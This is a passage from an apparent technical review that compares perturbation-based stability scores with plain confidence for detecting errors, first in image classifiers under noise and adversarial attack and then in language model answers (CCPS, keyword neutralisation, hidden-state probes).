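| Groups of five final layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.073, and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. In the other four groups, consistency had the higher AUROC in only 9 of 153 evaluations. Using a different formula didn't help much. One variant follows the probability of the original class, as a decay curve does, instead of the highest probability. It scored 0.817 on the frozen convolutional networks, about the same as the original formula. Making all six changes stronger lowered the AUROC of consistency on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks from about 0.90 to 0.755.

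These results concern consistency on its own. To test whether it adds anything to the margin, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they checked whether the logits of wrong predictions moved further than those of correct ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. This test measures how far the logits moved but not in which direction, so it could miss a difference if wrong predictions moved towards the boundary more often. Label stability does depend on direction, but its AUROC within the groups was only 0.535.

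They also looked at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, where extra information would be most valuable. The AUROC was 0.508 for label stability, 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the margin. The consistency score probably did better than label stability because of softmax. The same small shift in the margin changes a probability of 0.91 about eight times as much as one of 0.99. Even among confident predictions, this part of the score therefore partly repeats the original confidence. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used confidence and margin changed its AUROC by 0.001.

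Averaging confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image did beat confidence on the original alone, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.920 on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks. In tests like these, averaging confidence over the copies seems a better use of the extra computation than measuring disagreement between them.

### A matched test with adversarial decay

The two papers may disagree because they used different perturbations. Kalita and Singh used mild changes unrelated to the predicted class, while Yan and Weng used attacks on the predicted label. Faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an L2 length of about 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 picture, yet it flipped only about 6% of labels in the frozen convolutional networks. The median attack that flipped a correct prediction on Yan and Weng's standard ResNet18 had an L2 length of at most 0.05. Correct and wrong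 predictions with equal margins could therefore respond alike to noise and blur but differ in how steeply the margin falls along the most damaging direction.

The redundancy condition also applies to attacks, where it depends on whether the margin falls faster for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same logits. Bennette and colleagues' search for confident errors suggests that it sometimes does. If so, the two papers are compatible, and only a stability score based on attacks provides information that confidence doesn't.

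But the type of perturbation can't be the whole explanation, because the radius detected errors less well than confidence on ImageNet even though both scores came from the same network. The models also differed, since Yan and Weng retrained whole networks, whereas most of Kalita and Singh's networks had frozen features. The most similar models in the two studies are the CIFAR-10 networks that learned their features from CIFAR-10 itself. Consistency scored only 0.016 below confidence on those networks, so a radius may also be more likely to help with networks of this kind.

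A matched test would run both kinds of perturbation on the same images and the same ordinarily trained network. The attack would target the predicted label on every image, at several sizes, and the experimenter would record the margin and the probability of the original class at each size. One statistical model would then predict whether the network was correct from the original logits alone, and a second would also use the decay. If the second did better on held-out images, decay would add information beyond the logits. Repeating this with the six mild changes would show whether that gain depends on using attacks.

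Such a test needs many confident errors. Kalita and Singh had about 15 per evaluation among predictions with confidence above 0.90, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.08. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes roughly 200 confident errors. Good networks misclassify only a few hundred of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. ImageNet would be a better choice because it has 50,000 validation images and networks make far more errors on them.

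A measure of this kind can also be computed for large networks. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) divides a margin by the length of its gradient, as in the first-order distance, but takes the gradient with respect to the features in a late layer instead of the pixels. The margin is the top logit's lead over the average of the next four, which is steadier than its lead over the runner-up when there are many classes. The calculation takes little compute because the gradient passes back through only the end of the network. However, the result depends on how the network scales its features, so it can't replace the robust radius in a test of pixel perturbations.

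### Noisy images

The redundancy condition is most likely to fail when something has distorted the logits. Suppose a network labels two noisy pictures "cat", based on the cat in the first and on the noise in the second. Slight blur removes some of the noise, so it should weaken the second prediction more than the first, even if both had the same logits before the blur.

Kalita and Singh found this pattern on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption. Averaged over all 19, consistency was slightly worse than confidence at detecting errors (0.828 against 0.835). But on the four kinds of noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. A score based on blur alone did better still, with 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. On noisy images, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. Across the 19 corruptions, the more overconfident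 the networks were, the more it helped to combine the consistency measurements with confidence.

Using this would require knowing what kind of corruption to expect. When Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence on labelled images with the same corruption, the AUROC on noisy images rose by 0.13. The gain was 0.009 when they trained it on clean images only, and 0.002 when they trained it on every family of corruption except noise. On blurred images, a model trained on the other families did worse than confidence alone. The consistency score could also be used by itself, without labels, but that would help on noise and hurt on blur.

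Yan and Weng report that their method beat the other scores on all 15 corruptions they tried, even though they had tuned every method on clean images. If that advantage came from the radius and not from their special training, attacks on the predicted label would be useful for more kinds of corruption than a fixed set of mild changes.

### Attacked images

Adversarial attacks distort confidence even more than noise does. In the test described earlier, where confidence usually ranked attacked images above clean ones, Kalita and Singh had predicted in advance that consistency would do better. These are the average AUROCs over 42 evaluations for telling clean images from attacked ones:

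| Largest change to a pixel value | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of late-layer features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Consistency beat confidence in every evaluation. It was also much better at ranking errors in a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.32 for confidence at a perturbation size of 2/255. The best detector in the table applied the same six changes but measured how far they moved the features in a late layer, so the predicted label and its probability left out useful information.

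In the third row, the attacked image had the higher score in about 94% of pairs at 8/255, so it was usually more stable than the original under faint noise. This may seem odd because attacked images are generally thought to be fragile, but their fragility depends on how far the attack continued after the label changed.

In the linear classifier from the first section, the margin of 2.0 falls by about 307 per unit of perturbation, so the label changes at ε = 0.0065. If an attack stops at 0.0066, a change of 0.0001 in the opposite direction restores the original label. An attack that continues to 8/255, or 0.0314, leaves the image 0.0249 past the boundary, which makes the wrong label almost four times as robust as the right one was. In general, if the original image has radius r and the attack has size ε, the attacked image has radius ε − r, so it is more stable than the original whenever ε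 is more than twice r.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, explain the fragility of many attacked images in the same way. Many attacks stop soon after the label changes, whereas training tends to leave ordinary images further from the boundary. They used the estimator CLEVER to compare 100 test images from each dataset with attacked versions. These are the average estimated radii:

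| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 3.557 | 0.385 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack left images almost on the decision boundary. The one-step attack always moves an image by the full ε, and on CIFAR-10 it left images nearly as robust as the originals. Computing a CLEVER score can take several minutes per image, so Zhao and colleagues instead count how many steps a new attack needs to change the label again, and treat images that need few steps as suspicious.

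The radii from Liu and colleagues show the same dependence on the attack. On their first MNIST network, images attacked with a single step of size 0.05 had an average radius of 0.0066, while a step of 0.1 raised the average to 0.0091, making the images more stable. Both radii exceed the average of 0.0056 for the network's natural errors. On their main CIFAR-10 network, images attacked with a step of 0.1 had the same average radius as correctly classified ones, 0.0017. This is far below the radius of nearly 0.1 that the linear formula gives, because a deep network has other boundaries nearby.

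Combining signals may be more reliable than using any one alone. Gursoy and Mansard combine their boundary measure with a score computed from all the logits and a test of whether the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. On four ImageNet networks, the combination had a higher average AUROC for detecting attacked images than any of 15 existing methods.

An attacker who knows which signals a detector uses can weaken them, so good results against attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector don't guarantee security.

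### Protecting uncertainty estimates

Perturbations can also distort a model's confidence without changing its label, which would mislead anyone who uses confidence to decide which predictions to check. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) examined whether adversarial training also protects against this. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability. For each image, they searched for the lowest and highest entropy that a perturbation within a set limit could produce. A narrower range means that the uncertainty estimate is better protected.

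Part of the protection follows directly from stable labels. With two classes, entropy is highest exactly at the decision boundary, so if no permitted perturbation can reach the boundary, none can make the model completely uncertain. For perturbations that create false certainty, Ledda and colleagues give a different argument. Suppose the true probability of a class is z and an attack can shift the model's probability by β. In an idealised two-class model, the probability that minimises the adversarial training loss is

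z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is 0.82. The model starts out less confident than it should be, so it takes a stronger attack to make it overconfident.

Of the 23 adversarially trained networks tested, 21 were underconfident on clean images, and only 9 were overconfident after perturbations designed to raise confidence. The average entropy range was between 0.34 and 0.92 for the CIFAR-10 networks, out of a possible 2.30, excluding one network whose design makes gradient-based attacks unreliable. For the ImageNet networks, it was between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. The experiment included no networks with standard training, so it doesn't measure how much of this protection comes from adversarial training.

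Measurements like these rely on attacks, which may miss the worst perturbation. For medical image classifiers, *CalCErt* (2026) instead guarantees an upper limit on how much any perturbation up to a given L2 size could worsen calibration in each confidence bin. It calculates this limit from a cap on how fast the model's confidence can change as the input changes, without retraining the model.

### Confident errors and feature-space scores

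Networks can also make confident errors on ordinary images, without added noise or an attack. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that confidence misses some of these errors because it discards most of what the network computes. Just before its final layer, the vision transformer they studied represents each image as 768 numbers, called features. To a first approximation, a small change in an image's features affects confidence along only one direction in this 768-dimensional space. Two images can therefore have the same confidence but very different features.

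Most of those differences are of little use. Shin and Kim tested many scores based on features, alone and in combination with confidence. On its own, a score that compared an image with training images of its predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than one that compared it with all training images. When they combined each score with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because confidence already largely measures how well an image fits its predicted class.

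What did survive was information in the less prominent directions of the feature space. Their method, CANARY, first finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. It then measures how far the remainder of a new image's features lies from the remainders of training images in the predicted class. If the distance is unusually large, the image is atypical of that class in ways that barely affect its confidence. The method converts both this distance and the confidence into percentiles among correct validation predictions, and combines them:

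S = w · ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) · ln(typicality percentile)

Suppose w is 0.9. An image with a confidence percentile of 0.8 but a typicality percentile of 0.02 scores −0.59. A less confident but more typical image, with percentiles of 0.7 and 0.6, scores −0.37 and so ranks as more reliable.

The gains are consistent but small. Shin and Kim tested five networks on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and unusually difficult natural images, making 385 comparisons. CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded that of confidence in 379 of them and was never more than 0.0002 lower. CANARY raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 for the transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network whose confidence was least reliable. When two versions of the same transformer had different final training, the gain was also larger for the version whose confidence was worse at detecting errors.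 In Kalita and Singh's results on noisy images, consistency likewise helped most where confidence was most misleading. But another score doesn't always help when confidence detects errors poorly. In Yan and Weng's retrained networks, confidence had a lower AUROC on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, yet ImageNet is where the radius did worse than confidence.

CANARY can't catch an error if the image's features look typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim suggest that distance to the decision boundary might help detect such errors, but they haven't tested this. Some of these errors may also be stable. Kalita and Singh trained the final layer of a network on CIFAR-10 after removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures. The share of birds and cats it recognised fell from 77% to 9%, but its label stability on these pictures under the six mild changes fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

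## Perturbation tests on language model answers

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. At each step it works like an image classifier, with logits, a softmax and a logit margin, except that its classes are the 100,000 or more tokens in its vocabulary. The tests in the earlier sections therefore apply fairly directly to a single token, but they are harder to apply to a whole answer.

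### How text differs from images

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts the way pixel values can, because even replacing "large" with "big" swaps one token for another. Researchers handle this in two ways. Some change the text itself. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), for example, rewords a problem without changing its meaning and checks whether the answers still agree. Others keep the text fixed and perturb the vectors that the model computes from it. These vectors are continuous, so researchers can draw a decay curve, but most of the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any text that a person could type.

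The output also complicates these tests because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "The capital is Paris" 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.05. The most likely wording has a probability of 0.50, but the three correct wordings total 0.95. A perturbation that turns "Paris" into "It's Paris" changes the first token but not the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) requires a confidence score to stay the same when the wording changes and respond when the meaning does.

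Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities. For example, 20 tokens at 0.95 each come to only 0.36. Taking the geometric mean instead removes the effect of length, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the crucial date has 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.93.

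Even for a single token, the probability measures how likely that token is to come next, not whether the answer is true. A popular misconception can be a very likely continuation. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problems of wording and length because the answer is one letter, but they still have this problem.

### CCPS step by step

The closest thing to a confidence decay curve for language models is CCPS, which Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. It works on the final hidden state, the list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest model they tested) that the output layer converts into logits. For each token of an answer that the model has already given, the method does the following:

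1. Feed the model the question and the answer up to that point, and take the final hidden state h that produced the token.
2. Compute the gradient of the token's loss, −ln p, with respect to h, and scale it to length 1. This gives the direction d in which the token's probability falls fastest.
3. Move h along d by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units, and compute new logits each time.
4. Summarise the original and perturbed outputs in 75 numbers, called features.
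5. Feed the features to a small neural network that has learned to predict whether the answer is correct. Its output is the new confidence score.

The attack is meant to lower the model's confidence in its own answer, as in any confidence decay curve. It computes only one gradient per token and then follows a fixed direction.

Twelve of the 75 features describe the original output, including the token's probability, the logit margin and the entropy. Three describe the perturbation as a whole: the length of the gradient before scaling, the perturbation size at which the top token changes, and the total loss of log-probability. The other 60 are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, over the five steps, of 15 further quantities. One of these quantities is the distance between the original and perturbed hidden states. By construction, it is 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 for nearly every token,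 so the four features computed from it are nearly constant.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the small network on about 18,600 questions from public datasets, then tested it on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, and on the harder MMLU-Pro. They used MMLU both as multiple choice and with free answers of up to 30 tokens, which another language model graded.

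On average, CCPS had about 55% lower calibration error than the strongest earlier method, and its AUROC was 6 points higher. The main methods compared with it were LitCab, which learns a correction to the logits, and calibration tuning, which trains the model to judge its own answers. The table gives the AUROC of the better of these two, then that of CCPS.

| Model | MMLU, options | MMLU-Pro, options | MMLU, free answers |
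|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.771, 0.771 | 0.636, 0.679 | 0.709, 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.653, 0.816 | 0.680, 0.740 | 0.693, 0.666 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.782, 0.833 | 0.601, 0.772 | 0.682, 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.672, 0.828 | 0.703, 0.778 | 0.623, 0.664 |

The gain averages about nine points on each of the multiple-choice tests but less than one point on free-form answers. This may be partly because a correct free-form answer can be worded in different ways, so a small perturbation can swap one good opening word for another and make the answer look fragile.

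Some of the calibration figures for the competing methods look wrong. For LitCab on the 32-billion model, the paper reports a calibration error of 43.2% on MMLU and a Brier score of 15.9%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and it can't be smaller than the square of the calibration error, which is 18.7% here. At least one figure must be mistaken, or they describe different scores. The 55% average improvement is calculated using this calibration error, so it may be too high.

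### The missing ablation

The baselines also don't include the plain probability of the answer token or its margin, so the results can't show whether CCPS detects errors better than a confidence score the model already computes.

Training the network on the 12 original features alone could show how much the perturbation contributes, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't report this ablation. They do estimate how much each feature influences the network's predictions. The entropy of the original output was consistently important, but so were many features of the perturbed states, such as the margin after perturbation and the perturbation size at which the top token changed. They conclude that the response to perturbation provides critical signals. However, a feature can be influential even if it mostly repeats the information in another. For example, if the network had only the margins before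 and after perturbation, and the two rose and fell together, it might use both but do just as well with either one.

### Straight-line logits

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that the perturbation adds much. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, write the output layer of a language model as a single multiplication, z = Wh, where z is the list of logits and W has one row of weights, w, for each token in the vocabulary. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which restates the CCPS procedure, places the perturbed state directly before this layer. Nothing else happens between the perturbation and the logits, so

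z(ε) = W(h + εd) = z(0) + ε·Wd

Every logit changes at a constant rate, so unlike the curve of a deep image classifier, this one bends only because of softmax.

The direction d is just as simple. For a token t, differentiating the loss gives

gradient = μ − w_t, where μ = Σ p_k w_k

so the attack moves away from the weights of the chosen token and towards the average weights of all tokens, each counted in proportion to its original probability. The output weights are the same for every question. The original logits therefore determine the probabilities, the probabilities determine the direction, and the direction determines how fast each logit moves. If two predictions have the same token and the same full list of logits, their curves are identical, even if one is right and the other wrong. This is the redundancy condition from the previous section, and for CCPS it holds automatically.

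The curve can still add something to a summary of the logits, such as the confidence or the margin. When only two tokens have any real probability, the formula for the gradient reduces to the line between their weights, and the margin becomes

m(ε) = m₀ − ε‖w_t − w_r‖

where r is the rival token. The steepness is the distance between the two rows of weights. Here are two made-up multiple-choice answers with equal margins but different rivals:

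| Top two letters | Distance between weights | Probability at 0 | At 4 | At 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| A, then C | 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |

Confidence in the second answer decays faster because of its runner-up letter. This helps detect errors only if, at the same margin, the model is wrong more often when its top two letters are A and C than when they are A and B. Among questions with the same top two letters, the steepness is the same, so the perturbation size at which the answer changes ranks the answers exactly as the margin does.

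The weights have a more complicated effect when more tokens compete. Liu, Wang and colleagues showed this on Llama 3.1 8B with a related stability score, which estimates how far the hidden state can move before the probabilities change by a set amount. They kept the probabilities fixed and artificially moved the weights of ten rival tokens closer together or further apart. The score rose and fell as predicted for 90% of the prompts. So stability and probability are different quantities, although in a real model the weights are fixed and only the mix of rival tokens varies.

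In practice, features of this kind may still be useful as a compact summary. The network that CCPS trains for multiple-choice answers has only 9,542 adjustable numbers and could hardly take in all 128,256 logits of the Llama model. But one could also summarise the logits without an attack. The exact robust radius of the hidden state needs no search at all, because with a linear output layer it is the smallest value, over all rivals, of the logit difference divided by the distance between the weights:

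r = min (z_t − z_k) / ‖w_t − w_k‖

CCPS doesn't test whether the computation in the earlier layers is robust to changes in the question. That computation can be wrong and still end in a very stable state. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added the clarification "7 days" to one arithmetic word problem, accuracy dropped from 100% to 0%, while the stability score rose from 8.2 to 47.0. The logit margin also rose, from 3.25 to 5.23, so measuring confidence would not have revealed the mistake either.

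### Errors from a misleading keyword

Changing the question tests the whole network. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* to try to explain why a model answers incorrectly even though it can state the relevant facts when asked directly. One of their examples asks for a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars, and offers Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as choices. The second clue rules out Clapton, yet the model chooses him. Both musicians are associated with the label, but if the training text links it more strongly with Clapton, that association can outweigh the second clue.

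To test this account, Tong and colleagues used ScientistQA, in which each question describes a scientist and offers two names. They measured the model's preference between the names by average log-probability per token, then neutralised one keyword by replacing its input embedding with the average over the whole vocabulary. In questions that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong, this shifted the preference by 0.453 on average, compared with 0.037 for unrelated phrases of the same length. In questions it had got right, the shift was 0.500. Wrong answers were therefore no more sensitive to a single keyword than correct ones, so sensitivity alone wouldn't have distinguished them.

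The difference lay in how the keywords combined. In 19.3% of keyword pairs in wrongly answered questions, one keyword clearly favoured one name and the other keyword the other name. In correctly answered questions the share was 13.7%. Tong and colleagues then took 91 errors with such opposing keywords and sampled ten new answers for each:

| Keyword neutralised | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
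| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong name | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favouring the right name | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

As with the dog with the pale hand in the first section, removing the misleading cue can leave enough evidence to produce the right answer. This result is better evidence than the image examples because removing random phrases matched for length and position had much less effect than removing the misleading keyword, leaving the share of right answers at 38.0%. However, all 91 errors contained opposing keywords by design, so the table doesn't show how many errors work this way.

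Tong and colleagues also tested where the associations come from. They trained three models further on invented biographies, repeating some facts more often for one person than for another. The more unequal the repetition, the more the models later favoured the person for whom the fact had been repeated more often, though the effect was about ten times as strong in one model as in another.

### The paired-candidate test

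Tong and colleagues' detector scans each question twice, because sensitivity alone doesn't identify errors. It splits the question into two-word phrases, neutralises each in turn, and records how the model's preference between its original answer and one alternative changes. It then deletes the phrase with the largest effect from the text and repeats the scan. The deletion should shift the preference to the right answer if the original answer was wrong, and leave no clear preference if it was right.

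With Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on these responses had an AUROC of 0.910 on ScientistQA questions where a separate test had shown that the model had the relevant knowledge. On all ScientistQA questions, it was 0.794. Tong and colleagues expected this drop, because removing a misleading keyword can't bring out knowledge that the model lacks.

The classifier that scored 0.910 receives the hidden states from the unperturbed question and answer, along with the changes that perturbation causes in them. The unperturbed states account for most of its performance on familiar material. The table shows the AUROC with the unperturbed states alone and with the changes added. The last two columns are for a classifier trained on scientists and tested, without further training, on athletes, musicians and buildings.

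| Model | Scientists, unperturbed | Scientists, both | New subjects, unperturbed | New subjects, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.896 |
| Mistral | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.695 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.627 | 0.829 |

CCPS lacks this ablation. The result is encouraging for perturbation, particularly on new subjects, because perturbation added information beyond the hidden states that the classifier received. Tong and colleagues also compared the full detector with the original preference between the two answers, a kind of logit margin. On the known ScientistQA questions, that preference alone had an AUROC of 0.653 for Llama, compared with 0.908 for the full detector. But the full detector also uses the hidden states, so this comparison is weak evidence about perturbation, and they didn't match correct and wrong answers on confidence.

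The test also benefits from having an alternative answer, which a user may not have. In ScientistQA, whenever the model is wrong, the alternative is the correct answer. When Tong and colleagues withheld the alternative and tracked only the probability of the given answer, a measure closer to a decay curve, the AUROC on known questions fell from 0.902 to 0.866 for Llama and from 0.861 to 0.758 for Qwen.

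The detector was weakest on GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Its AUROC with Llama was 0.747, below that of a simple classifier on hidden states (0.806) and of SelfCheckGPT (0.790), which samples further answers and checks whether they contradict the first. Tong and colleagues suggest that mistakes in such problems are spread over many intermediate steps, so there may be no single phrase to remove. Perturbation still caught something SelfCheckGPT missed, since combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.821 in a separate set of runs.

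Their keyword account doesn't explain all of the detector's successes either. Its best score with Llama was 0.949, on TriviaQA. Yet when Tong and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA errors by behaviour, only 11.2% looked like cases of a misleading context. In 85%, the model failed a direct test of the relevant knowledge.

The study also casts doubt on one of the comparisons in the CCPS paper. SAPLMA, an older classifier that uses hidden states without perturbing them, performed at chance level in every CCPS test. Tong and colleagues used it with the same Llama model and got an AUROC of 0.657 on all ScientistQA questions and 0.840 on TriviaQA. Their test was easier because they trained and tested SAPLMA on the same kind of question, but the results show that it can do better than chance.

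### Newer tests against plain confidence

The newer tests use models with at most 8 billion parameters, smaller than the largest in the CCPS study and far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. Most of the tests also need access to hidden states or token probabilities. For closed models, Tong and colleagues suggest deleting keywords and comparing the written answers, but they haven't tried it.

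*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) compares its method with plain confidence. The method trains a classifier on hidden states and uses perturbations during training to make it sensitive to stability. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.707 for the probability of the answer, 0.788 for an ordinary classifier on hidden states and 0.865 for the one trained with perturbations. On MMLU the three scores were 0.575, 0.793 and 0.800, so nearly all of the improvement came from using the hidden states. Across 12 comparisons on three models, training with perturbations changed the ordinary classifier's score by between −0.004 and +0.076.

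The most direct test at equal confidence comes from Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Confidence*. They gave five models the 500 competition problems of MATH500 and put a prefix before each problem. The prefix was a short series of vectors that act like extra tokens, tuned to make the model more confident. They added faint random noise to the prefix eight times and had the model write a new solution each time. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of a solution's tokens, and instability as the variance of that confidence over the eight solutions.

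For each model, the researchers split the problems at the median instability. Without noise, accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points higher on the stable half than on the unstable half. Higher confidence on the stable problems might explain this gap, so they sorted the problems into five groups by average confidence and compared stable and unstable problems within each group. In four of the five models, accuracy was still clearly higher on the stable problems, by 8.7 to 30.5 points. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, the gap was 5.4 points and could have been due to chance. Instability was closely correlated with confidence in that model (−0.72), so it added little information beyond confidence.

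This result is more favourable for stability than the one Kalita and Singh found with mild changes to images. One reason may be that the noise acts on the whole computation, including every later step of the solution, whereas CCPS perturbs only the input to the last layer. But a weakness of the comparison at equal confidence is that it measures accuracy on the same eight noisy solutions that supply the variance. If noise makes a model switch from a right solution to a wrong one in half of the runs, accuracy falls and the variance may rise simply because the solutions differ. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their first comparison by scoring a separate solution written without noise, but they didn't match the problems on confidence. Scoring that separate solution within the five confidence groups would avoid both problems.
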